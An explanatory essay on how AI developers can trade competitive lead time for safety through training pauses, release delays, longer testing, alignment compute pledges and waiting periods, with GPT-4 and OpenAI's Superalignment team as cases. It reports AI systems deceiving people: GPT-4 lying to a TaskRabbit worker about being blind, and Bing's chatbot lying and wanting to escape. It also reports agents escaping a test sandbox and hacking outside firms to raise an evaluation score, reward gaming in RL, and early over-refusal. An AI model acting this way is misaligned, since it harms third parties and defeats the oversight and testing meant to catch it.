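# How an AI developer could spend its lead on caution

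## What a lead in AI is and the ways it can be spent

A lead in artificial intelligence (AI) is the time a rival would need to match what the leading developer has now, usually given in months. Only a handful of companies can have one, because only a handful build frontier models, which are models at or near the highest general capability reached so far. In the United States, these companies are chiefly OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models; in China, they include Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai. A company with a lead can try to widen it or sell a product that nobody else can offer yet. It can also spend the lead on caution, which means working more slowly and carefully than it otherwise would, knowing that its rivals will come closer in the meantime.

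Whether a company should do so depends partly on what it would do with the time. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) that slowing down made little sense in 2023, because the models of that year were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently in the world, so researchers could learn little from them about the dangers of stronger ones. He thinks current models are worth studying, and that an extra year or two of alignment research (work on making AI systems behave as their developers intend) could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. But a year or two is much more time than any single company can spare. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, had told TIME that February, in an interview quoted by Futurism, that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". The two positions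 are compatible, because extra time can be valuable even if one developer acting alone can gain only a little of it.

### From pretraining to general release

Which work a developer can stop depends on the stage its model has reached. The first stage, pretraining, usually takes the most computing power. During pretraining, the model learns to predict large amounts of data. This produces the weights, a very long list of numbers that holds everything the model has learned. Anyone who copies the weights has the model, so developers guard them against theft.

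In reinforcement learning (RL), the next stage, the model attempts tasks such as writing a program. A scoring system grades each attempt, and the training process adjusts the weights so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more common. Much of a model's skill at long, independent computer work comes from RL, but so do some of its bad habits, because a model can learn to score well without doing the task.

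The next stage is pre-deployment testing, in which the developer's staff, and sometimes outside assessors, check the trained model for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer systems, and dangerous behaviour, such as evading the limits they have set. In internal deployment, the developer uses the model for its own work, including research on the next model. This has become a large part of how AI companies operate. Anthropic disclosed in June 2026 that Claude wrote more than 80 percent of its internal code, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. The developer then releases the model to a group it chooses (limited release), and later to any paying or registered user (general release).

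Training, testing and use can overlap. Developers test unfinished versions during training, and their engineers may be working with a new model well before the release tests end. A model can also be dangerous before its release. In July 2026, OpenAI revealed that its agents (AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves) had escaped a locked testing environment and hacked into at least two outside companies while trying to score higher on a cybersecurity evaluation, according to Axios. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that Amodei has since proposed a law requiring a risk assessment whenever a company begins to train a frontier model or use one internally, as well as when it puts one on sale.

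### Capability lead and release lead

A developer can keep a finished model internal for months, so there are two ways to measure its lead. Its capability lead is how far its best model is ahead of its competitors' best models, including unreleased ones. Its release lead is how far its best publicly available model is ahead of theirs.

Suppose developer A finishes a model in January and uses it internally, but doesn't release it to customers until June. Developer B finishes an equally good model in April and releases it that month. A has a capability lead of three months, and B has a release lead of two months. A customer comparing products in May would conclude that A had fallen behind, even though A had been using its model since January to help build the next one, which may be increasing its capability lead from three months to four.

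Outsiders can measure only the released models, and they usually do so by subtracting dates. The tracker *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) applies this method to scores from Artificial Analysis, a firm that puts models through a common set of tests. It calculates a model's lag as the time between the earliest date on which any proprietary model reached the same score or better and the model's own release. In the data of June 2026, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 had a score of 51, which OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had reached 3.4 months earlier. The best proprietary model at that point, Claude Fable 5, had a score of 60. The lag of 3.4 months measures how long ago the leaders were where Z.ai is now, whereas the lead, by definition, is how long Z.ai will need to get from 51 to 60. The two are equal only if the follower repeats the leader's past pace.

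### How large leads are now

In November 2026 Amodei said US companies were rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models, according to an Associated Press report carried by WPXI. He knows about his own company's unreleased models, so he is better informed than most. But he was explaining why a six-week delay at Anthropic was a substantial concession, and a smaller lead makes that concession look more generous. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks the American lead over China is larger than Amodei says, especially if the test is whether Chinese developers could advance the frontier themselves after catching up.

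Independent figures exist for open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Many of the strongest are Chinese, so their lag is a rough guide to China's. The research group Epoch AI combines many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. It found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 points, which is about the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. An earlier edition of the comparison found a gap of three months and around 7 points.

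The lag is longer than average for some capabilities. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page put it at six to seven months for cyber capabilities, and a test of reasoning about furniture assembly had found a lag of about seven months in September. A developer deciding whether it has time to hold back a model because of its hacking skills should presumably use the cyber figure, which gives it more time than the general index suggests.

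Among the American companies, first place in Epoch AI's table changed hands four times in under four months, going by the models' release dates. It passed from OpenAI to Google with Gemini 3 Pro on 18 November 2025, back to OpenAI with GPT-5.2 on 11 December, to Google again with Gemini 3.1 Pro on 19 February 2026, and back to OpenAI with GPT-5.4 Pro on 5 March. The margins are also tiny. For example, GPT-5.2 beat Gemini 3 Pro by 0.27 points, when the uncertainty range for each model spans about ten. It would be safer to say that the two companies were level for the whole period.

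Anthropic is never first in that sequence. Yet on 7 April, Axios reported, the company revealed Claude Mythos, an unreleased model that had found security flaws in widely used software that had gone unnoticed for nearly two decades. Rivals could not have predicted this from a ranking of released models.

A lead of a given number of months represents more capability when AI is improving faster. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff in autumn 2026. According to WPXI, METR estimated that the company was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year before, with much of the speed coming from AI's help. If that is right, Anthropic now makes roughly as much progress in three months as it did in six in 2025, at least on tasks of that kind, so a three-month delay would now give up more progress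 than it did then.

### Five ways to spend it

Developers have four long-standing ways of turning a lead into caution, and a fifth appeared in 2026. They differ in which stage they interrupt.

| Form | What stops | What continues |
|---|---|---|
| Pausing training | Pretraining or RL of one or more models | Sale and internal use of finished models; safety research |
| Delaying release | Limited or general release of a finished model | Internal deployment; training of the successor |
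| Lengthening pre-deployment testing | Release, until the extra tests end | Examination and repair of the model; often internal deployment too |
| Moving computing power to alignment research | The capabilities research that those chips would have done | Every other activity, with fewer chips |
| Keeping a new model out of capabilities research | Use of the new model to make future models more able | Safety work with the new model; capabilities research with older ones |

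"Pausing training" can apply to one run or all of them, and it can mean interrupting a run or delaying its start. Anthropic has done both in ways that customers would not have noticed. In the summer of 2026, it halted training of some unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents, according to *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026). It later postponed the pretraining of its next model but kept selling its current ones, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026).

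Delaying release and lengthening the tests look alike from outside, since both keep the model off the market. But extra testing produces information that the developer can act on by retraining the model, adding safeguards or deciding not to release it. A delay without extra testing may produce nothing, though it can give other people time to prepare, for instance by fixing software that the model could attack. The major developers already test their models before release, as thezvi points out, and he thinks it would be insane not to. So a developer uses up some of its lead only when it tests more than it would have done anyway.

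Moving computing power to alignment research is the least noticeable of the five. Chips that run alignment experiments cannot train the next model at the same time, so the research slows the company's progress, but there is no particular day when the company postpones a launch and it doesn't have to announce anything. Moving staff works in much the same way.

The newest form is a waiting period, a fixed time after training during which capabilities researchers may not use the new model. It is aimed at recursive self-improvement, the loop in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which then do the same. A developer that immediately uses its new model to help build the next one gains speed at once, and a waiting period delays that gain. Anthropic announced an experimental period of 14 days in November 2026, as Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for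 AI guardrails in new essay*. Amodei wants a law that would start at 60 to 90 days, with an exemption for safety work, according to Diario TI. A waiting period is close to the reverse of delaying release, because the company could in principle sell the model on the first day and still keep its own capabilities researchers from using it.

### Slowing alone, slowing together, and merely being late

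When one developer spends its lead, the gap to its rivals shrinks. When all developers slow down together, the gaps can stay as they are, which is much of the appeal. Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would give companies time for safety work without losing commercial advantage or the American lead. In July 2026, 1,224 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter, which thezvi reprinted in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for such pacing. Their stated reason was that each company and country is under intense pressure "not to unilaterally slow". They did not call for an immediate slowdown.

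Axios described the situation as a prisoner's dilemma. Everyone may be safer if all developers slow down, but each does better for itself by going fast, whatever the others choose, so all go fast. A lead slightly reduces this pressure. A company that stops for six weeks will still be in front if it was three months ahead, but not if it was one month ahead. The size of the lead limits how cautious a developer can be on its own if it insists on staying first.

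Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that a leading company can do more than a follower to pull the industry towards safer practices, through recruitment and customers as well as by example, though he concedes that being ahead also accelerates the field. On that view, a company that spends its whole lead loses some of its influence. thezvi doubts that the influence is worth the acceleration, since a company that races to stay in front induces others to race too. Amodei himself accepts that a company can set an example from second place, so if thezvi is right, falling to second would harm the world less than it would harm the company.

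A model can also be late for reasons unrelated to caution. New data centres open behind schedule, training runs fail, and a finished model may turn out too expensive to serve or too weak to sell. A company delayed in these ways isn't spending its lead on safety, even if it later mentions safety in a press release. A delay counts as caution if the company would have gone ahead on the earlier date had it cared only about its product and its costs. Pauses after an accident are harder to classify, because a company whose agents have just broken into someone else's computers may have little choice about stopping, but it still gives up time that it can use well or badly.

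To judge any such step, one needs to know what stopped and what continued, since a company that announces a halt may say little about the work that went on. It should be possible to state what the company gave up in months of lead or lost revenue. What it gained might be a repaired flaw, better-guarded weights or a research result, but extra time counts as a benefit only if someone used it. It also matters what an outsider could check. A critic of Anthropic's postponed pretraining wrote in Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* that nobody outside the company had seen the original start date or would see the day the run began.

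## Longer testing before release: GPT-4 in 2022 and 2023

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it on 14 March 2023. OpenAI had a large lead at the time. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, GPT-4 scored 86.4 percent, while the best model from any other developer had scored 75.2 percent, according to OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). OpenAI spent only part of the time between training and release on caution, and some members of the public were using GPT-4 before the release date. Even so, people have often said that OpenAI held back a finished model for six or eight months to make it safe.

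### Six months or eight

An early version of OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card* (a document on the model's risks and the company's precautions) reported eight months of safety research, risk assessment and iteration. The same sentence in the current version gives six months, and a footnote adds that some safety work, such as testing earlier checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training), began even earlier. OpenAI also said in its launch announcement that it had spent six months "iteratively aligning" the model.

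A little over seven months passed between early August and 14 March. The eight months are probably the whole interval since the end of training, rounded up, and the six months are probably the part in which OpenAI worked steadily on the model's behaviour. In the card, OpenAI doesn't explain the change.

"Finished training" is also misleading. It most likely refers to pretraining, because OpenAI kept adjusting the model with reinforcement learning afterwards. The GPT-4 that customers received in March therefore differed from the August version.

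### What OpenAI did with the time

In August 2022 OpenAI began recruiting outside experts to red-team the model, or look for ways to make it do harm. More than 50 took part, from fields such as cybersecurity, chemistry, nuclear risk, law and healthcare. Each spent between 10 and 40 hours on the work over several months, according to the Financial Times (2023). The test period was therefore long but included little outside testing. If that range holds for all 50, they worked between 500 and 2,000 hours in total, which is at most about a year's work for one full-time employee.

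The testing still turned up things that a quick check would have missed. Weapons experts found that GPT-4 sometimes saved several hours of research compared with a search engine, though they couldn't get it to design new biochemical substances. Another tester connected the model to a literature search, a catalogue of chemical suppliers and a program that plans syntheses. With these tools, it found alternatives to a leukaemia drug that could be bought. The tester ordered one and received it at home, although the supplier had asked for a university or laboratory address. The substance ordered was harmless, but OpenAI noted that the same steps could find substitutes for dangerous compounds.

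The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit, tested whether GPT-4 could copy itself to new servers and acquire money and computing power without human help. ARC ran the model in a loop that let it execute code, reason in steps and delegate work to copies of itself. In one task, the model asked a worker on the odd-jobs site TaskRabbit to solve a CAPTCHA. When the worker asked if it was a robot, the model claimed to have a vision impairment. ARC found that the versions it tested were ineffective at replicating on their own.

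But ARC never had the final version, which could handle longer texts and was better at solving problems. It also couldn't fine-tune the model (train it further on the task in question), which might have brought out more ability. OpenAI wrote that ARC would need to test the final version and fine-tune it before anyone could judge the released model reliably. It released the model anyway, after seven months, with only a preliminary answer to one of the most serious questions about GPT-4.

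The rest of the work was further training. Human trainers wrote model answers and ranked GPT-4's attempts from best to worst. A reward model learned to predict those rankings, and its predictions served as the scores in reinforcement learning. OpenAI added another source of reward, a copy of GPT-4 that compared each answer with a written rubric. It rewarded refusals of harmful requests, but also answers to harmless ones, because early versions refused too much. OpenAI also used the red-teamers' findings in this training. For example, it collected extra data to teach the model to refuse questions about making dangerous chemicals.

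OpenAI reports that GPT-4 complied with requests for disallowed content 82 percent less often than its predecessor, GPT-3.5. GPT-4 may have been better from the start, so this figure doesn't measure the effect of the extra months before release. A comparison with an earlier version of GPT-4 is more useful. OpenAI reports that its work on made-up facts raised accuracy from 30 percent in an earlier version to around 60 percent on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions. The company acknowledged that users could still get round the safeguards with carefully written prompts.

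This training was also ordinary product development. OpenAI said that without it, the model needs careful prompting "to even know that it should answer the questions", so the company could not have sold it as a chatbot in August. A developer with no interest in safety would still have needed some of the seven months, and OpenAI has never published a schedule that separates safety work from product development. The company was already using GPT-4 for its own programming, sales, customer support and content moderation, so the wait reduced its lead in released products much more than its lead in capability.

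### What forecasters expected a longer delay to do

OpenAI worried about how its rivals would react to GPT-4's release. It used the term "acceleration risk" for the danger that racing between developers would lower safety standards, spread bad norms and bring powerful AI sooner. OpenAI gave this risk as one of its reasons for spending six months on safety work before the launch.

To study the risk of acceleration, OpenAI recruited forecasters with strong records in forecasting competitions. It asked them how changing GPT-4's launch date, publicity and sales method would affect concrete indicators of acceleration. They predicted that waiting a further six months and launching more quietly than with GPT-3 would each reduce acceleration.

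OpenAI published the direction of these predictions but not their size or the number of forecasters, and it called the method experimental. Readers can't tell whether the forecasters thought six more months of delay would slow rivals by a week or by half a year, which they would need to know to decide whether the delay was worth it.

OpenAI didn't wait the six months. It said it doubted the quiet launch because recent releases had shown that low-key publicity has limited effect when people can easily try a new ability. It was presumably thinking of ChatGPT, released in November 2022. It gave no reason for rejecting the delay. Perhaps it did so because it had already waited seven months and customers were ready to pay, but a company that lists racing among its main concerns should explain why it turned down an option that its own forecasters expected to reduce racing.

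The prediction also suggests that a developer loses less than a month of its lead for each month it delays, because some of what rivals do is a response to the release. They see what is possible and what customers will pay for, and they move staff and money accordingly. OpenAI found in a separate analysis that GPT-4's most likely international effect was to increase demand for competing products in other countries. If the company had released GPT-4 in September 2023 instead of March, that response would have started later, and OpenAI would have lost less than six months of its lead. How much less depends on how many rivals were already on course to match GPT-4 without seeing it.

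### Bing had it first

OpenAI didn't fully control when the public first used GPT-4. On launch day, Microsoft vice president Yusuf Mehdi confirmed that anyone who had used the new Bing search preview in the previous five weeks had already used an early version of the model, GeekWire reported. Microsoft had invested billions in OpenAI and was building OpenAI's technology into its own products.

Microsoft opened the preview to a limited group of users. Bing's chatbot told the New York Times columnist Kevin Roose that it was in love with him and wanted to escape its search engine, according to Fortune (2023). It insulted other users and lied to them. Microsoft restricted the chatbot's answers, then needed months of work before it could allow long conversations again. OpenAI had warned Microsoft against rushing GPT-4 into Bing, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by Business Today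 (2023).

Microsoft probably released the chatbot even earlier in India. Fortune noted that users there seemed to have encountered it months before Roose did. According to Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*, The New Yorker reported in April 2026 that Microsoft had quietly tested GPT-4 in Bing in India in 2022, against OpenAI's advice and without clearance from the two companies' joint safety board. Microsoft has written that the board did review GPT-4. Both accounts can be true if Microsoft ran the Indian test before the board had finished its review, or outside the board's process.

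GPT-4's test period stopped delaying its release no later than early February, when Bing's preview users got access to an earlier version of the model. OpenAI was still running adversarial tests on the launch version about a month later, on 10 March. Rivals could find out what GPT-4 could do before OpenAI announced it, though few people knew for certain which model they were using. A test period delays release only if it binds everyone who has the model, and a partner with its own product and launch date may not accept that.

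### From months to days

OpenAI's tests became much shorter over the next two years. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that staff and groups had recently had just days to assess the company's models. It cited eight people familiar with the matter, according to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). Some testers had less than a week, and one of them called this "reckless", as quoted in City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*.

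The usual comparison of six months for GPT-4 with a few days in 2025 exaggerates how much testing time fell. The six months included retraining the model and turning it into a product, while the days in 2025 were for evaluation alone. OpenAI had also begun automating some of its tests by the time of GPT-4, and an automated test can do in an afternoon what took people a week. Still, the sources described fewer resources and less thorough work, which automation doesn't explain. The models of 2025 could also do more than GPT-4, so there was more to test.

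In February 2025, Anthropic delayed the release of Claude 3.7 Sonnet by days after members of its safety team told Dario Amodei that people might be able to use the model to create biological weapons. He ordered more tests, although competitors were preparing their own releases and he was closing an investment round that valued the company at more than 61 billion dollars. After almost a week, the team concluded that the model was less capable than they had feared, and Anthropic released it. Infobae, relaying Bloomberg's account, quotes Amodei calling the decision "painful".

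A company that finds it painful to wait a week won't voluntarily wait six months. Part of the difference from 2023 is that leads are now shorter. OpenAI could spend seven months testing GPT-4 and still be well ahead of every published rival at release. In the winter of 2025–26, the developer in first place in Epoch AI's table changed about once a month, so one that tested for as long as OpenAI did in 2022 would have been overtaken before it finished. However, the reports of shortened testing date from spring 2025 and don't show how long outside evaluators had with the models of 2026.

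### What extra weeks can find

Extra time helps most when testers use it to try something new. The tester who connected GPT-4 to chemistry tools found a risk that wouldn't have shown up in a list of questions typed into a chat window. Fine-tuning the model for the task, which ARC couldn't do, also takes time. So does repairing a flaw, because the developer has to collect training data, retrain the model, and test whether the repair worked and whether it broke something else. A team with only a few days can find a problem but will struggle to fix it and check the fix.

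Repeating the same tests is much less useful. If a team finds half of the remaining flaws each month, it finds 50 percent of the original flaws in the first month and less than 2 percent in the sixth, but each month uses up the same amount of the developer's lead. A new method or a new group of experts can raise the rate of discovery again, which is a reason to bring in different testers instead of giving the same ones more time.

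Some flaws will survive any realistic test period, because a few dozen experts can't try everything that millions of users will. Software engineer Shane Jones publicly pointed out that GPT-4 would sometimes generate images from prompts in Morse code that it refused in plain English, and OpenAI credits him in the system card. It wouldn't be sensible to delay a release to rule out a flaw like this one. A limited release with close monitoring will probably find more such flaws than another month of testing. That approach works only if the harm from the first few failures is tolerable, so it's a poor way to find out whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon.

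### When testing is caution

The expected value of another week of testing is the chance that the results change what the developer does, multiplied by the harm that the change avoids. If no result would change what the developer does, the extra week doesn't make this release any safer, however thorough the tests are, though the developer may still learn something for its next model.

By this standard, the week spent on Claude 3.7 Sonnet was caution even though the result was reassuring, because Anthropic had decided beforehand what a bad result would require. Its policy sorted models by danger. A model at the second level might give instructions for a biological weapon, but unreliably or with no more detail than a web search. A model at the third level could significantly help a person with basic technical knowledge make or use such a weapon. If Claude 3.7 Sonnet had reached the third level,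 Anthropic would have had to tighten its security and block dangerous answers. If it couldn't do so at once, it would have had to weaken the model deliberately or postpone the release.

OpenAI planned differently for GPT-4o in 2024. Its testers knew they would have little time, so they agreed on a fallback with company leaders. If the tests showed anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version that the team had already examined, a company representative said, according to the Sun Journal. A bad result could therefore change which version customers received, while the launch could still go ahead. A problem that both versions shared, or one that took more than a few days to find, would have been harder to act on.

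By then OpenAI also had a written rule. According to the *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), it could deploy a model only if the model's risk score after safeguards was "medium" or below, and could develop it further only if the score was "high" or below. A rule like this makes it harder to explain away a bad result just before a launch, although OpenAI both wrote the rule and scored its own models.

OpenAI retrained GPT-4 to refuse requests that the red-teamers had shown to be dangerous, but it's much less clear that any test result could have changed the release date. OpenAI released the model before ARC had run its most important tests. If the account of the Indian trial is right, Microsoft had given users access to GPT-4 months earlier, without waiting for the board whose approval it needed.

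## Computing power for alignment research: OpenAI's 20 percent pledge of 2023

In July 2023, less than four months after it released GPT-4, OpenAI promised 20 percent of its computing power, or "compute", to research on how people could control superintelligence (AI systems much smarter than humans). The promise would use some of OpenAI's advantage without requiring it to delay a product. OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to do the research and aimed to solve the problem within four years. The team lasted ten months, and people familiar with its work say it never received anything close to 20 percent.

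Computing power was central to the plan because OpenAI wanted to use it in place of researchers. The team aimed to build an AI system that could do alignment research about as well as a person, then run it on vast numbers of chips. To build it, the team needed a way to train models on tasks too difficult for people to grade, using other AI systems to help with the grading. It also planned to search automatically for bad behaviour, and to deliberately train some misaligned models to test whether its methods caught them.

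### Two readings of 20 percent

The pledge appears twice in OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023). At the top, the company wrote that it was dedicating 20 percent of the compute it had secured so far "to this effort". Further down, it promised a fifth of "the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" for work on aligning superintelligence.

Taken literally, the pledge was to use a fifth of the computing power OpenAI had secured by 5 July 2023 for alignment by July 2027, which is a fixed amount. On the broader reading, alignment research would get 20 percent of whatever computing power OpenAI had in each of the four years. Press coverage encouraged the broader reading. The South China Morning Post left out the words "to date" and wrote of the power OpenAI "has secured over the next four years". Jan Leike, who led the team with OpenAI's chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, also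 dropped the qualification when he tweeted that "20% of compute is not a small amount", according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating 'Superintelligent' AI* (2023).

The schedule was also unclear. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites one person familiar with the team, who said its members never learned whether they would get 20 percent in each of the four years, 5 percent a year, or 1 or 2 percent for three years and the bulk of it in the fourth.

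Suppose OpenAI had 100 units of computing power in the first year, all of it secured by July 2023, and its total then doubled every year.

| Year | OpenAI's total | 20 units spread over four years | 20 units every year | 20 percent of the growing total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 5 | 20 | 20 |
| 2 | 200 | 5 | 20 | 40 |
| 3 | 400 | 5 | 20 | 80 |
| 4 | 800 | 5 | 20 | 160 |
| Sum | 1,500 | 20 | 80 | 300 |

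Under the broadest reading of the pledge, alignment research gets 15 times as much computing power over the four years as it does under the narrowest, and 32 times as much in the last year. Under the narrowest reading, it gets 1.3 percent of all the computing power OpenAI has in the period.

OpenAI's computing power has grown faster than this, at least as measured by spending. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI spent about 7 billion dollars on computing power in 2024 and has committed to about 50 billion for 2026. That is a sevenfold increase in two years, whereas annual doubling would have produced a fourfold one.

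The starting amount is also uncertain, because AI companies order chips long before they use them. Anthropic, for example, buys capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, according to *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* in Tom's Hardware. If OpenAI counted its orders as "secured", the 20 percent included more chips, but the number was still fixed. OpenAI gave no total in the announcement.

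The choice of reading also determines how much of its lead OpenAI was offering to give up. A company that doubles its computing power every year and gives 20 percent of it to alignment, as the broad reading requires, has as much left for everything else as it had in total about four months earlier. The narrowest reading requires hardly any sacrifice, with a setback of about four weeks in the first year and three days in the fourth. The loss of lead would probably be smaller in each case, since progress also depends on researchers' ideas and some alignment research improves products. Still, four months is about as long as any lead one American developer now has over another, so the broad promise would have been a serious sacrifice.

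### What the team received

Half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told Kahn of Fortune that OpenAI never allocated the 20 percent. The team got its chips through the ordinary budget, which the company revised every quarter, and it got far fewer than it expected. Researchers who needed more between revisions could ask for "flex" compute, meaning extra chips for new projects, but OpenAI's leaders routinely turned down the team's requests. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, told the team about the refusals, and chief technology officer Mira Murati took part in the decisions.

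The team did publish some research. In December 2023 it described experiments in which a weaker model successfully controlled a stronger one. But one person told Kahn that the shortage of chips held up the team's more ambitious ideas.

His sources disagreed about when the team's chip shortage began. In November 2023, Sutskever, then on OpenAI's board, voted to dismiss chief executive Sam Altman. The company soon rehired Altman, and Sutskever never returned to work. Five people said the shortage became worse after that, and sources said the team had lost the only person with enough influence to win arguments over its budget. Another source said the team had been short of chips from the start. If so, the dispute over Altman can't fully explain the shortage.

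Sutskever and Leike both left OpenAI in May 2024. Leike wrote on X that safety culture had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". According to Palazzolo's *What Altman Will Do to Make OpenAI Live Up to Its Name*, he also thought the team had too little say over the company's work, so more chips alone might not have kept him. OpenAI told the team's roughly 25 remaining members that it was disbanding the team and reassigning them. Bloomberg reported that the company would fold the team into its broader research (Goldman 2024). Fortune's *Exodus at OpenAI* (2024) reported that by August, nearly half of OpenAI's staff working on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AI about as capable as a person) had left.

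OpenAI didn't respond to Kahn's requests for comment. Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, thanked Leike on X and wrote that OpenAI had to "keep elevating our safety work to match the stakes of each new model". In the rest of their reply, as Kahn describes it, they wanted to put more effort into testing models under development and less into theories about how to make future ones safe, and they called for "harmony of safety and capabilities".

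It's hard to say whether OpenAI broke its promise. In 2026, according to Tech Brew, The New Yorker reported that the team had received only about 1 to 2 percent, on the oldest hardware. That is too little if OpenAI meant to spread the 20 percent evenly over four years, but it fits a schedule that left most of it until the fourth year. OpenAI had also promised the compute to alignment research rather than to one team, and expected "many teams to contribute", so it could count work done elsewhere in the company. The four years don't end until July 2027. But a promise that lets a company hold back most of the compute until the last year is of little use to researchers who need it sooner.

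### Where a developer's computing power goes

To check a promise like OpenAI's, an outsider would need to know how the company divides its chips among different kinds of work. The best public estimate is Epoch AI's for 2024, which started from figures in documents that OpenAI had given investors. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $1.8 billion on inference (running finished models for users) and about $5 billion on research and development.

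*Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that roughly 500 million of the 5 billion went to final training runs, the runs that directly produced released models such as GPT-4o and GPT-4.5. The other 4.5 billion went to work such as experiments at various scales, the generation of artificial training data, and models that OpenAI never released. Final runs therefore took about 7 percent of all OpenAI's computing power, serving users took about a quarter, and experiments and other research took about two thirds.

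These numbers are rough. The investor documents included projections for the last months of 2024, and Epoch AI had to guess that a research cost spread over "multiple years" covered two. Its estimate of the cluster that trained GPT-4.5 ranges from 40,000 to 100,000 chips. But Denain and Wu found a similar pattern when two Chinese developers went public. Final runs took 12.3 percent of research and development spending on compute at Z.ai and 22.6 percent at MiniMax, compared with 9.6 percent at OpenAI.

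To give a large share of its chips to alignment, a developer therefore has to take most of them from experiments, unless it serves fewer customers. In 2024, 20 percent of OpenAI's computing power would have cost about 1.4 billion dollars. That is nearly three times what Epoch AI estimates OpenAI spent on all its final training runs, including GPT-4.5's, so cancelling those runs would not have freed enough.

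Neither estimate has a separate category for safety, and safety work takes place in every category they do include. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests is part of its final training run. Alignment experiments count as research. Checks on a model in use add to the cost of running it, and OpenAI's monitoring in 2026 had a computing overhead of 20 percent.

No developer appears to have published the share of its computing power that went to safety in 2025 or 2026. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the company filed on 26 October to sell shares to the public, doesn't appear to include this figure. Tom's Hardware calculated from the filing that Anthropic spent 8.9 billion dollars on compute in the first half of 2026, including 2.4 billion on serving customers and at least 5.9 billion on training, research and internal use. Anthropic treats its chips as a single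 shared resource and doesn't disclose how it decides what share goes to each use.

A company that wanted to publish the share of its computing power that goes to safety would first have to decide what counts as safety work. The first item in OpenAI's 2023 plan was a way to train models on tasks that people can't grade. Such a method might help people control a superintelligent system, but it would also help a company sell a model that does harder work. Reducing made-up facts also makes a model both safer and more useful. Tech Brew quoted Altman as telling The New Yorker that OpenAI would still run "safety projects, or at least safety-adjacent projects", and a company could call many experiments safety-adjacent.

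A stricter count would include only the experiments that a company wouldn't have run anyway for its products, because those are the ones that use up its lead. But that count would depend on what managers would otherwise have done with the chips, which an auditor can't look up.

### Automated alignment researchers

In 2023 OpenAI hoped to build an automated alignment researcher, and by August 2026 Anthropic had a limited version. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) describes agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 that searched for training methods to correct ten known faults in small open-weight models. The faults included deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false belief), claims that a source doesn't support, and compliance with jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's refusals).

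For each fault, four agents first surveyed the published research. Five other agents, the automated researchers, then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each proposed a method, described it in a short paper before seeing any results, and submitted its code to another copy of Claude for approval. The agent then trained the small model for about half an hour on a single Nvidia H200 chip. A separate program scored the trained model, and the result appeared on a leaderboard and a forum where the five could build on one another's work.

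A method's score on each test was the share of the possible improvement it achieved, (*s* − *b*)/(1 − *b*), where *b* is the original model's result, *s* is the retrained model's result, and 1 is the best possible result. A rise from 0.6 to 0.8 gives a score of 0.5. Each fault had three to five such tests, and the agents tried to raise the geometric mean of the scores, which is zero if any score is zero. A method that worked against two kinds of jailbreak but failed completely against a third therefore had an overall score of zero.

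Chen and colleagues also rejected any method that made the model significantly worse at maths, general knowledge or following instructions. The agents could not copy answers from a stronger model. The researchers hid one further test from the agents to find out whether the improvements were general.

The top method beat the original model on the held-back test for all ten faults. The chosen methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger, and nearly always did better than the original model in Petri, a tool that puts a model through adversarial conversations. But in a separate set of runs on sycophancy, the complete system closed only 23 to 29 percent of the gap.

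For comparison, 28 people with an average of two and a half years in AI safety spent up to eight hours each devising methods for seven of the faults. The best automated method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this wasn't a fair contest. The people couldn't improve their proposals after seeing results, while the agents' winning score was the best of about 150 attempts, some of which will have been lucky. The agents also had little to beat on three of the seven faults, where no human idea both passed the check on general abilities and scored above zero.

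Price may matter more than whether the automated or human researchers did better. An automated researcher costs about 4 dollars an hour in Claude usage fees, while the study's human participants earned 150 dollars an hour. Running five agents for 48 hours would cost 960 dollars, excluding the cost of the training chips, which is about what one person would earn in six and a half hours.

Chen and colleagues also tried the method on a model close to Anthropic's own products. Claude Sonnet 5 spent around 60 hours creating training data for an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of its alignment training. After training on about 2,400 examples, that version scored 65 percent on an audit covering the ten faults, compared with 72 percent for the released Opus 4.8. This is impressive for so little data, but Sonnet had spent those hours improving performance on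 that same audit, so the score probably overstates how well the method works.

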